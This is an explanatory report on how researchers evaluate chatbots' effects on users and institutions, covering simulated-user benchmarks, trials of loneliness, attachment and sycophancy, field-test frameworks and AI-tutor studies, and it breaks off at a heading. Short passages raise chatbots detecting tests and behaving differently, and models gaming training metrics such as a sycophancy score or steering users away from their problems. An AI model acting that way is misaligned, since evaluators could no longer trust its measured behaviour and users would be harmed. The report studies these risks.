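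Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes Elevate, in which simulated users praise terrorist attacks, build arguments for extremism or justify violence as a response to a grievance. Earlier benchmarks mostly checked whether a model would write extremist material on request. Elevate uses longer conversations in which the user may never ask for anything forbidden.

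The scenarios draw on publicly available intelligence research. The panel that reviews them includes people who have worked directly with those leaving violent movements and can recognise when a simulated user sounds wrong. The team compares human and AI judges but treats the experts' ratings as the standard, which should make the scores more credible than those of an unchecked AI judge. But the test has no human participants, so it can measure whether a chatbot endorses violence but not whether it would push somebody towards it.

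### From a chatbot's behaviour to an effect on a person

A low score is evidence of harm to users only if the simulated users behave like real ones, the judge recognises the behaviour, and the behaviour affects people as the evaluator expects. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues make no claim about the last condition, and write that passing a metric on support for agency does not show that users become more autonomous.

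Simulated users can be implausible. In one conversation in the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, the user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while continuing to chat. GPT-5 responded as if this were normal. Experts rated 81.4% of a sample of ImpactBench conversations as somewhat or very realistic, but a simulated user can sound realistic and still be unusually persistent. Real people may give up, change the subject or ask a friend. They may also return every night for months, which a simulated conversation of six or even 20 turns cannot reproduce.

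The chatbot may also detect that it is being tested, a possibility that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not rule out. This could bias the results in either direction, because the model might behave better as a result or produce the failure that the scenario seems to call for.

Developers may train their models to pass these tests, especially when the metrics are public. In the course-choice example, a model could learn to end every recommendation with "What matters most to you?" The judge might count this as an invitation to reason, while learners still follow the recommendation. Juneja and Lomidze suggest using their harm classifier as a training signal. That could make companion apps safer, but it would create the same problem as OpenAI's use of a sycophancy score in training GPT-5. Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping some scenarios secret and using a different judge for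 the final test.

Despite these weaknesses, evaluators can use simulated users for some tests they could not run on people. No ethics committee would let researchers send patients with eating disorders to an app to find out whether it encourages them to starve. Like the standard scores, simulated conversations are quick enough to repeat for each update before any customer receives it. They can also cover rare situations that would take a very large sample of real conversations to find.

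Some chatbot responses are unacceptable whether or not they affect what a user does. If a chatbot promises to help someone with an eating disorder go without food, the developer has good reason to fix it at once, without waiting for evidence that a user followed its advice. But a claim that a chatbot weakens students' ability to think for themselves depends on what happens to the students.

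## Studying the effects on people who use chatbots

To learn whether a chatbot weakens students' thinking or makes lonely people lonelier, researchers have to measure the people who use it, usually more than once. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "interaction harms" for gradual changes in behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated use.

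### Why some harms need repeated use to appear

Every reply in a long series can pass a safety test while the series as a whole does damage. Ibrahim and colleagues describe three ways this can happen:

- Small effects add up. One slightly biased summary of a job application may make no difference, but a recruiter who reads hundreds of them may start to judge applicants differently.
- Attachment takes time. A sympathetic reply is harmless in itself, but months of sympathetic replies may lead someone to depend on the chatbot.
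- Some chatbot behaviour appears late. A model may express human-like desires only after several turns of conversation.

### Planning a human interaction evaluation

Ibrahim and colleagues propose three principles for studying how chatbots affect the people who use them, covering the scenario, the impact and the participants. An evaluator might, for example, want to study people who ask a chatbot for advice after a quarrel with a friend.

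The evaluator designs the scenario by specifying why and how people use the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish between deliberate misuse, unintended harm to the user and unintended harm to someone else. For example, advice about a quarrel with a friend could harm the user, the friend or both. They also list five ways of working with a chatbot, ranging from handing over a whole task to open-ended conversation.

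To measure impact, the evaluator writes down each suspected step between the chatbot's behaviour and its effect:

the chatbot takes the user's side → the user feels more certain of being right → the user does not apologise → the friendship ends

An experimenter can give some participants a flattering version of a chatbot and others a more balanced one. A questionnaire can then measure how certain they feel, and a follow-up interview can establish whether they apologised. Counting flattering replies would measure the chatbot's behaviour but not these effects on participants.

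Evaluators must also choose how people take part. Experiments with live participants can establish cause and effect, which logs cannot, but they are expensive and somewhat artificial. Simulated users can misrepresent people, especially members of marginalised groups.

Experiments with people can also make cheaper tests of the chatbot alone more useful. Once researchers have shown that a particular behaviour affects people, developers can check each new model for that behaviour without repeating the experiment every time. They would still need to repeat it occasionally, because the same behaviour may affect teenagers or users of another product differently.

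### Sycophantic advice after a conflict

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested part of the process by which flattery could damage a relationship. Participants who received sycophantic advice about a conflict were less willing to take steps to repair it than those who received non-sycophantic advice. In two of the paper's studies, they also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies more highly and said they were more likely to use it again.

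The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. The researchers found this difference in an exploratory analysis and treat it as only a possible cause of the result. An experiment could test it by adding the other person's perspective to otherwise flattering replies.

The result strengthens the case against relying on user ratings, because people preferred the advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship. However, this willingness is an intention, and some people who say they will apologise never do. Repairing a relationship is also not always better, since a person may be right to leave an abusive partner. An evaluator could partly address both problems by contacting both people in the relationship some weeks later.

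### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (2025) studied loneliness and dependence over a longer period in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

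Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, socialising with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5. The comparisons differ in how well they support a claim about cause:

| Comparison | Main result | Did random assignment create the groups? |
|---|---|---|
| End of the study with the start | Participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less | No. Everyone used a chatbot |
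| Voice with text, at equal daily use | Voice users were less lonely (by 0.03–0.04) and less dependent (by 0.07–0.11) | Partly. Participants chose how long to talk |
| Personal with open-ended conversations, at equal daily use | The personal group was lonelier (by 0.03) but less dependent (by 0.06) | Partly, for the same reason |
| Heavier users with lighter users | Heavier users were lonelier, socialised less, and had more dependence and problematic use | No |

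The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the overall changes. Something else could also explain the association between heavy use and loneliness. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

Comparing people with equal daily use can bring back differences between the groups that random assignment had removed. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while the two voice groups averaged 5.56 and 6.16, so six minutes was typical for someone with the engaging voice but unusually long for someone using text. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, whatever their usage, would avoid this problem.

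### How many people a trial needs

Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. In Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77 points at the start, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be about 0.08 points. To compare two equal groups, an evaluator needs roughly this many people in each:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

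Here *d* is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For a difference of 0.1, the formula gives 15.7 ÷ 0.01 = 1,570 people per group.

The 981 people were split across nine conditions, with about 109 in each, so the smallest difference that can be reliably detected between two conditions is √(15.7 ÷ 109) = 0.38. But Fang and colleagues pooled conditions in their main analysis and compared about 327 people per form of chatbot, which lowers the smallest detectable difference to 0.22.

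Measuring people at the start as well as the end makes a trial more sensitive, because the evaluator can remove differences that existed beforehand. If the starting and final scores have a correlation of *r*, the smallest detectable difference shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r²). For a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.6:

| People in each group | Smallest difference, final scores only | Smallest difference, using starting scores (r = 0.8) |
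|---|---|---|
| 109 (one of nine conditions) | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 327 (one form of chatbot) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 1,570 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The reported effect of voice on loneliness is smaller than the trial could reliably detect. If the coefficient of 0.04 is in scale points, it equals about 0.05 standard deviations. Two groups of 327 would give 80% power to detect that difference only if starting and final loneliness had a correlation of about 0.97. The result was statistically significant, but significant results from low-powered trials are more likely to exaggerate an effect. A company would need a larger trial before it could advertise voice as protection against loneliness.

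### When a trial finds no effect

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships.

With about 91 people per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.41 standard deviations, or about 0.25 after adjusting for starting scores. It therefore provides good evidence against a large average effect over three weeks, but little evidence about a small one.

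The word games were also a useful comparison because, four weeks after the trial, they had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Without the word-game group, an evaluator might have taken any continued use of the companion as a sign that it was unusually addictive.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial that examined whether a chatbot's friendliness creates attachment. The trial recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

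The researchers controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its replies. At a setting of −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at +1 it was very warm, claimed to have lived experiences and showed an interest in the relationship. Written instructions would have been easier to use, but in the researchers' tests users could talk a model out of a personality set this way.

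Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five settings. They also varied whether the conversations were about emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session, then answered questions again roughly a month later.

The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones. The ratings run from 0 to 100.

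| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was, 20th session | +4 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Feeling that the chatbot understood them | +10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
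| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

People became more attached to the friendlier chatbots even as those chatbots became less appealing. A company that collected ratings only after the first session would have overestimated the advantage in engagement almost threefold. The effects on attachment, engagement and future demand were strongest at a moderate setting of 0.5. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28, so ordinary products were already fairly close to that setting.

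The result for emotional health is more informative than the one from the word-game trial because its interval is narrow enough to make an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations unlikely in either direction. But this result only compares warm and cold chatbots, so it doesn't show how either compares with having no chatbot.

The topic of conversation had a small effect. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, which suggests that the policy discussions may have helped, rather than the emotional ones causing harm. This explanation is tentative because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

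#### Signs of dependence

Kirk and colleagues looked for people who reacted badly, meaning participants who liked the chatbot less over time but felt sadder when the week's conversations ended. About 23% fitted this pattern. It was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot than among those who used a relationship-avoiding one, or one extra person in every 23. When conversations with the relationship-seeking chatbot also covered emotional topics, the difference was about 9 points, or one in 11.

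The researchers call this a sign of dependency formation. The finding is based on the direction of two sets of ratings and doesn't establish that anyone lost sleep, neglected friends or failed to cut down. Some people may have been sad mainly because a paid, enjoyable study was ending.

Friendliness may also not be the only cause of the attachment. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of settings, but its warmer chatbots probably also agreed with users more. A further trial would have to vary warmth and agreement separately to find out which creates the attachment.

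### Dropout, self-report and model updates

People who leave a study early can change its result. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 of the 1,000 participants lonelier by one standard deviation and does not affect the rest. The true average effect is 0.10 standard deviations. If 80 of the 100 drop out and everyone else stays, the measured effect is 20 ÷ 920, or 0.02 standard deviations, even though only 8% of participants have left.

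In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 91% of those who began the conversations finished, and dropout did not differ between conditions. Dropout is therefore less likely to have greatly distorted the results, but it still could have, because people may leave a warm chatbot and a cold one for different reasons.

Surveys without random assignment have the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) concludes that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with people. But among those who kept using a chatbot, heavy use at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing at the second (−0.02, 95% interval −0.13 to 0.09). That analysis would miss anyone who had stopped because the chatbot was making them unhappy.

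Most of these findings also depend on what participants report about themselves. People may misremember how often they saw friends, or guess what the researchers hope to find. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may also behave differently because they know somebody is recording their conversations.

Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% did. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session. But the coldest chatbot also received many goodbyes, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly overall. The behavioural measure therefore gave weaker evidence for an effect of friendliness than the questionnaires did. People may say goodbye out of politeness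 as much as attachment.

Commercial chatbots can also change partway through a study. If every group receives an update on the same day, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the evaluator can't tell whether a change in week three came from the update or from three weeks of use. Enrolling people in different weeks helps, because the update reaches them at different stages of the study. Kirk and colleagues used a model with downloadable weights, which let them control exactly what participants used, but it was much smaller than the leading commercial models.

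### Exposing people to a suspected harm

A researcher who suspects that a chatbot causes harm has to justify asking people to use it. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethical approval and informed consent, and gave participants a button that ended the session and alerted the team. Participants pressed it only for technical problems. The researchers also provided educational resources every week and explained the purpose of the study at the end.

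Short sessions with ordinary adults are easier to justify because serious harm is unlikely, but this also means they reveal little about such harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a random sample of 2,028 users would include only one or two such people, far too few to measure how a chatbot affects them. A trial that screens out vulnerable people would include even fewer.

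Ibrahim and colleagues suggest simulations for some of these cases, such as young people's use of chatbots. An evaluator could also test a remedy by finding people who already use a chatbot heavily and randomly offering half of them a version that flatters less or suggests breaks. Nobody would use the chatbot more than before, and the difference between the groups would show whether the change helps. The evaluator would still have to introduce the new version carefully, because an update can distress people who are attached to a chatbot.

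For long studies, Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants revise their permission as the study continues. For example, someone who agreed to share conversations about work may feel differently after two months of discussing their marriage.

### Field tests under realistic conditions

Field tests give participants more realistic tasks and more freedom than most trials, in which researchers tell participants when to talk to the chatbot and what to discuss. In the position paper *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks capture a system's immediate output but not the longer-term consequences of using it. They propose field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over several days or weeks, under partly controlled conditions.

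Their requirements include random assignment, blinding where possible, protection for participants, and records of what people do as well as what the system writes. Kirk and colleagues' trial already met several of these, although it restricted people to preset topics.

Schwartz and colleagues want evaluators to combine field tests with red teaming. Suppose red teamers discover that a chatbot invents legal cases when a user presses it for more examples. Evaluators could then run a field test to measure how often ordinary users press it like this and whether they check the cases before using them.

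#### CIRCLE

Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, organise such work into six stages, each of which produces a document for the next. They illustrate the stages with a school that is worried about teachers and students relying too much on a chatbot:

| Stage | What happens in the school | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | School leaders, teachers and the community explain what worries them | Context brief |
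| Identify | Evaluators define over-reliance and choose ways to observe it | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Teachers with different levels of seniority and AI experience use the chatbot in trials | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Evaluators examine how often teachers review AI-written quizzes, along with transcripts and students' results | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Evaluators discuss the findings with the people who raised the concern | Stakeholder insights brief |
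| Extend | The school and district monitor use and learning, and revise the evaluation when conditions change | Continuous monitoring plan |

The early stages are the most useful part of the framework because they make evaluators start from the school's concern instead of an available dataset. The quiz measure needs more work, because a teacher who stops reviewing quizzes may be relying on the chatbot too much or may have learned that its quizzes are good. An evaluator could distinguish these cases by placing errors in some practice quizzes and recording whether teachers find them.

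CIRCLE also asks evaluators to recruit people who don't use AI and to give their answers more weight when the sample includes too few such people. This could bring some indirect users into the study, such as a student whose teacher uses the chatbot to set tests.

#### FRAME

Running all six stages may be too expensive for a single school. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe a shared alternative, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University. Sponsors would pay for large tests, and other organisations could use the results.

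FRAME has two planned parts, a testing sandbox and a metrics hub. In the sandbox, a remote panel of participants would work through realistic tasks and describe what they did, including when they ignored the chatbot or gave up. Automated scripts would run the same tasks without people. The hub would then turn the results into regular indicators of problems such as extra work, over-reliance and unequal performance between groups.

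Comparing the panel with the scripts is promising because it could show how much of a problem comes from the way people use the system. The medical-advice trial by Bean and colleagues found a large gap between how chatbots performed when tested alone and when people used them. But the sandbox replaces high-stakes situations with safer tasks to protect participants, and people may check an invented medical letter less carefully than one about their own child.

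#### What the frameworks have shown

*Reality Check*, *CIRCLE* and *Real-World AI Evaluation* explain how field tests should work but give no results showing that they work better than the alternatives. The school example is an illustration, FRAME's transport example is hypothetical, and FRAME's sandbox and metrics hub are still under development. Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters co-wrote all three papers, so the agreement between the papers is not independent support.

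Researchers could compare the methods directly by applying a benchmark, a short trial and a field test to the same chatbot before several schools adopt it. They could then follow the schools for a year to see which method best predicted the problems that appeared. The results would help evaluators decide whether field tests are worth their cost, which Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge is much higher than that of automated tests. Schwartz and colleagues also concede that feedback from thousands of people does not automatically reveal effects on democracy or the workforce.

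### Following users for longer

In an August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues call for long-term measurement of users to become a central task of language-model research. The controlled studies they cite lasted three to 12 weeks, but some people have now used chatbots for years.

They give an example of why dates matter. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring the subject, while someone who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be in greater danger. Both users can write the same amount of text, so a system that ignores the time between messages could treat them alike.

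Mitchell and colleagues call for measures of how people change, collections of conversations that span long periods, and training methods that take long-term effects into account. They recommend combining experiments, observation of ordinary use and simulations. Ibrahim and colleagues point to a study that has already paired an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of users, though such a study still lacks random assignment.

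Estimating people's mental state from their messages would be cheaper than asking them to fill in questionnaires. Mitchell and colleagues regard such estimates as weak approximations that researchers have to validate, but still suggest using measures of this kind as feedback in training. As with OpenAI's sycophancy score, a model might learn to improve the measure without helping users, for example by steering conversations away from their problems. Developers would therefore need an independent check, such as a later interview.

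A long study can stay useful after developers replace the model if the study examines a behaviour that later models share. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking and placed them on the same scale as the chatbot in their trial. An evaluator could score a new model the same way, use the trial to predict how attached people might become, and then check the prediction with a smaller group of users.

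## Measuring effects on institutions and populations

Even a long study of a chatbot's users would miss some of its effects on other people. A programmer who asks a chatbot one question instead of posting it on a public forum has hardly changed her habits. But if a million programmers each do this once, the forum loses a million questions, along with the answers that other people could have found by searching the web.

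Chatbots also affect people who don't use them. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a randomised trial of AI in teaching, which found that it can undermine students' learning and motivation. An evaluator who questioned only the teachers might have recorded the time they saved but missed the harm to students.

Some effects depend on how many people use the same system. An applicant who has a chatbot polish her cover letter may stand out if few others do the same. A trial that gave the chatbot to a handful of applicants would measure this advantage, even though it disappears once every applicant uses the chatbot.

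### Designs for studying groups

To find such effects, which belong to the systemic impact layer, evaluators compare whole groups or watch one closely:

| Design | What the evaluator compares | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | The same institution at two times | A first look, or a sudden change when little else is happening | Anything else that changed at the same time |
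| Difference-in-differences | The change in an affected group and the change in a similar, less affected one | The chatbot is already in use, but not equally everywhere | The groups may have been drifting apart anyway |
| Randomising classes or schools | Groups that get the chatbot by lot and groups that don't | An organisation has not yet introduced the chatbot | Few groups take part, and nobody can randomise a national labour market |
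| Ethnography | What people do and say over months of observation | Nobody yet knows what has changed or why | It covers few places and gives no estimate of size |

#### A worked difference-in-differences example

Suppose a programming forum receives 10,000 questions in the six months before a chatbot's release and 7,000 in the six months after. A before-and-after comparison gives a fall of 30%. But a similar forum, in a country where few people can use the chatbot, also shrank:

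| | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum whose users have the chatbot | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.70 |
| Comparison forum | 8,000 | 7,200 | 0.90 |

If the first forum had changed in the same proportion as the second, it would have received 9,000 questions. It received 2,000 fewer:

effect = 0.70 ÷ 0.90 − 1 = −22%

Researchers often do the same calculation with logarithms. Here ln 0.70 − ln 0.90 = −0.25, which they report as a fall of 0.25 log points.

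The estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both forums would have changed in the same proportion without the chatbot. An evaluator can't observe this directly but can check whether the forums followed the same trend beforehand. Suppose the first forum had already been losing 10% relative to the other every six months. It would then have received about 8,100 questions without the chatbot (10,000 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the effect would be −14%.

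The calculation also assumes that the chatbot did not affect the comparison forum. If some of that forum's users found a way to use the chatbot, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

#### Randomising whole groups

Random assignment removes the need to assume parallel trends, but assigning individuals can mislead when they share a classroom. Suppose half the students in some schools get a chatbot, and their teachers speed up lessons to suit them. These exam averages are invented:

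| | Students with the chatbot | Students without it | School average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools where half have it | 64 | 57 | 60.5 |
| Schools where nobody has it | – | 60 | 60 |

Comparing users with their classmates in the first set of schools gives an apparent gain of 7 points. But users gained only 4 points while their classmates lost 3, and the average school gained only half a point. An evaluator can discover this by randomly assigning whole schools, ideally to several levels of use.

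### Question-and-answer sites

Stack Overflow, the programmers' forum, provided some of the earliest evidence of a chatbot's effect on an institution. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that activity on the site fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared it with Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. They regard 25% as a lower bound, since ChatGPT may have drawn some questions away from the comparison sites too.

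The fall was larger for popular programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, according to INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*. This supports the explanation that people had moved to ChatGPT, which had been trained on more examples of those languages. A general loss of interest in the site would not obviously produce this difference between languages.

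*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examined Stack Overflow from 2020 to 2025 and found that the decline in questions was concentrated in easier subjects and in those with plenty of earlier posts. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research showing that the remaining questions are harder and longer. Wikipedia may have changed in a similar way. According to research cited in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), page views and edits fell more for articles that closely overlapped with what ChatGPT would write.

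Not every forum declined after ChatGPT's release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities where people ask for information with other Reddit communities that served as controls. In the six months after the release, posts in the information-seeking communities rose by about 5% (0.05 log points) relative to the controls. The margin of error rules out a fall of more than 3.4%, so any decline was much smaller than Stack Overflow's. However, the study's main window was short, and the largest changes in these communities came after it ended.

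People may leave a forum when a chatbot can serve the same purpose, and stay when they also want other people's experience or company. This would explain both results, but it is still a conjecture because Reddit and Stack Overflow differ in many ways. An evaluator should not apply the 25% figure to forums in general.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in how users rated the quality of Stack Overflow posts, which suggests that good contributions disappeared along with poor ones. The drop in questions could have been an improvement if the missing ones were repetitive. The decline may also affect chatbots, because their developers have relied heavily on Stack Overflow's public answers as training data.

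### Sameness of ideas and writing

Variety is a property of a collection of stories, so an evaluator who scores each story separately will never detect its loss. Suppose ten writers each produce a story with a different plot, and readers rate the stories 6 out of 10 on average. With a chatbot's help, the writers produce ten stories with an average rating of 7, but only three different plots. Each writer may be pleased, but readers of the whole collection have less to choose from.

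In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write a very short story and randomly offered them no AI ideas, one idea, or up to five ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories of writers offered up to five ideas 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than those written without AI. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another. They measured similarity by using software to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculating how close the lists were.

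In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that different models often gave very similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers described time as a river or a weaver. A market with many competing chatbots may therefore offer less variety than the number of brands suggests. However, the study compared only the models' outputs, and people may edit or reject what a chatbot offers.

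In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked participants from India and the United States to write about cultural subjects, such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards American styles. An average similarity score would not show that Indian participants did most of the adapting, so evaluators should report the direction in which each group's writing shifted.

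Researchers could easily mistake a change in style for a loss of variety. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned a new topic with or without AI. Those with AI wrote longer essays with shorter sentences and simpler vocabulary, and independent graders rated their essays more highly. Their test scores were also 0.25 standard deviations higher, and the gain persisted a week later. If every student's sentences became five words shorter, the average would change but the students would differ from one another as much as before. To show that the essays had become more alike, an evaluator would have to compare the spread of styles or ideas in the two groups.

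All of these experiments used set tasks over a short period. To find out whether published fiction or student essays have become more alike, researchers would need to compare large collections from before and after chatbots became common, preferably with a comparison group of writers who rarely use them.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools and universities can often introduce a chatbot in some classes before others, so researchers can randomise the order. Three such trials reported in 2026 gave very different results.

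*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks students questions to lead them towards an answer. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a test of Khanmigo, an AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, with students in Tennessee who were behind in mathematics. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a test at the University of Maryland of an assistant built on GPT-4o that drew on course materials.

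| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | Students in 53 year groups at 18 middle schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Duration | Eight weeks per class | Two school years | One semester |
| How students met the tutor | In pairs, during lessons planned by a teacher | During daily remedial sessions, if they chose to ask | Through the course website, if they chose to |
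| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | The median student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Outcome | Mathematics test: +0.26 standard deviations | Mathematics test: +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year | Final grades: −0.37 in sections of the same course |

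#### How much students used the tutor

How much students used the chatbots explains much of the difference between the two school trials. In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced each topic, had pairs of students work with Gemini, then led a discussion. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but they sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

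Oreopoulos and Low doubt that the AI tutor, Khanmigo, produced the gain. Their estimate is similar to those for Khan Academy practice without AI, and the trial changed the whole practice programme as well as adding Khanmigo. The result is good evidence about what happens when a school makes an AI tutor available, but not about what the tutor can do for a student who talks to it.

An AI tutor can teach well when people use it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned individual students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor before a test based on the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

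Comparing heavy with light users does not reliably measure the benefit of use. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), an article about Jing Liu's work, reports that middle-school students who regularly used Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. The regular users may already have been more interested in mathematics, which could explain the difference.

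Researchers usually report the effect of assignment to the tutor, whether or not students used it, because random assignment protects that comparison. They can then estimate the effect of use, but the answer depends on further assumptions. Google and Fab AI report that 12 hours with Gemini raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations. This is close to the overall effect divided by the share of students who reached 12 hours:

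0.258 ÷ 0.69 = 0.37

The division assumes that students who fell short of 12 hours, even those who reached 11, gained nothing. The same trial estimated a gain of 0.016 per hour, which would total only 0.19 over 12 hours if every hour helped equally. The 0.26 is the better figure for a school planning to buy the product because it requires neither assumption.

#### What students would otherwise have done

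A trial measures a tutor's effect relative to whatever the comparison group receives. Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, so extra help may have made a bigger difference there. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used some practice software in their comparison sessions. Students in Maryland's comparison courses could presumably use ChatGPT or another chatbot, so the trial measured the effect of adding an official assistant, not of having AI.

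#### The puzzle in the Maryland result

Low use makes the Maryland result harder to explain. The estimated effect across all courses was −0.29 standard deviations. If it came entirely from the 15% of students who used the assistant, each of them would have lost almost two standard deviations:

−0.29 ÷ 0.15 = −1.9

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the reported effect is implausibly large for so little use. About 40% of users had only one session. Only two instructors ended the semester with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer. The others left it in a mode that gives direct answers.

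The assistant could still have affected students who never opened it. For example, students might take an official tool as a sign that AI is acceptable and rely more on other chatbots. Liu and colleagues found that recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. This could reflect an effect on the whole class or a chance difference between instructors, who may differ in the activities they set and how strictly they mark.

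Chance matters more here than the 2,379 students suggest, because the researchers randomised only 30 instructors. Students in one class share a teacher, so each extra student adds less information than a student from a new class would:

effective sample = students ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here *m* is the average number of students per randomised group, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. If *ρ* is 0.1, an assumed figure, the two trials compare like this:

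| | Students | Randomised groups | Students per group | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 | 48 | 37 | about 390 |
| Maryland | 2,379 | 30 | 79 | about 270 |

The Maryland trial included more students but probably provides less information. Its estimate for all courses was also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result is a good reason for the university to investigate before giving the assistant to all 40,000 students, but it is weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades.

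By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). The trial combined random assignment with difference-in-differences, comparing each class with its past results. Most of the exams were on paper and supervised, so students could not have a chatbot answer for them. Final grades, however, may include homework done with AI.

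#### Who gained

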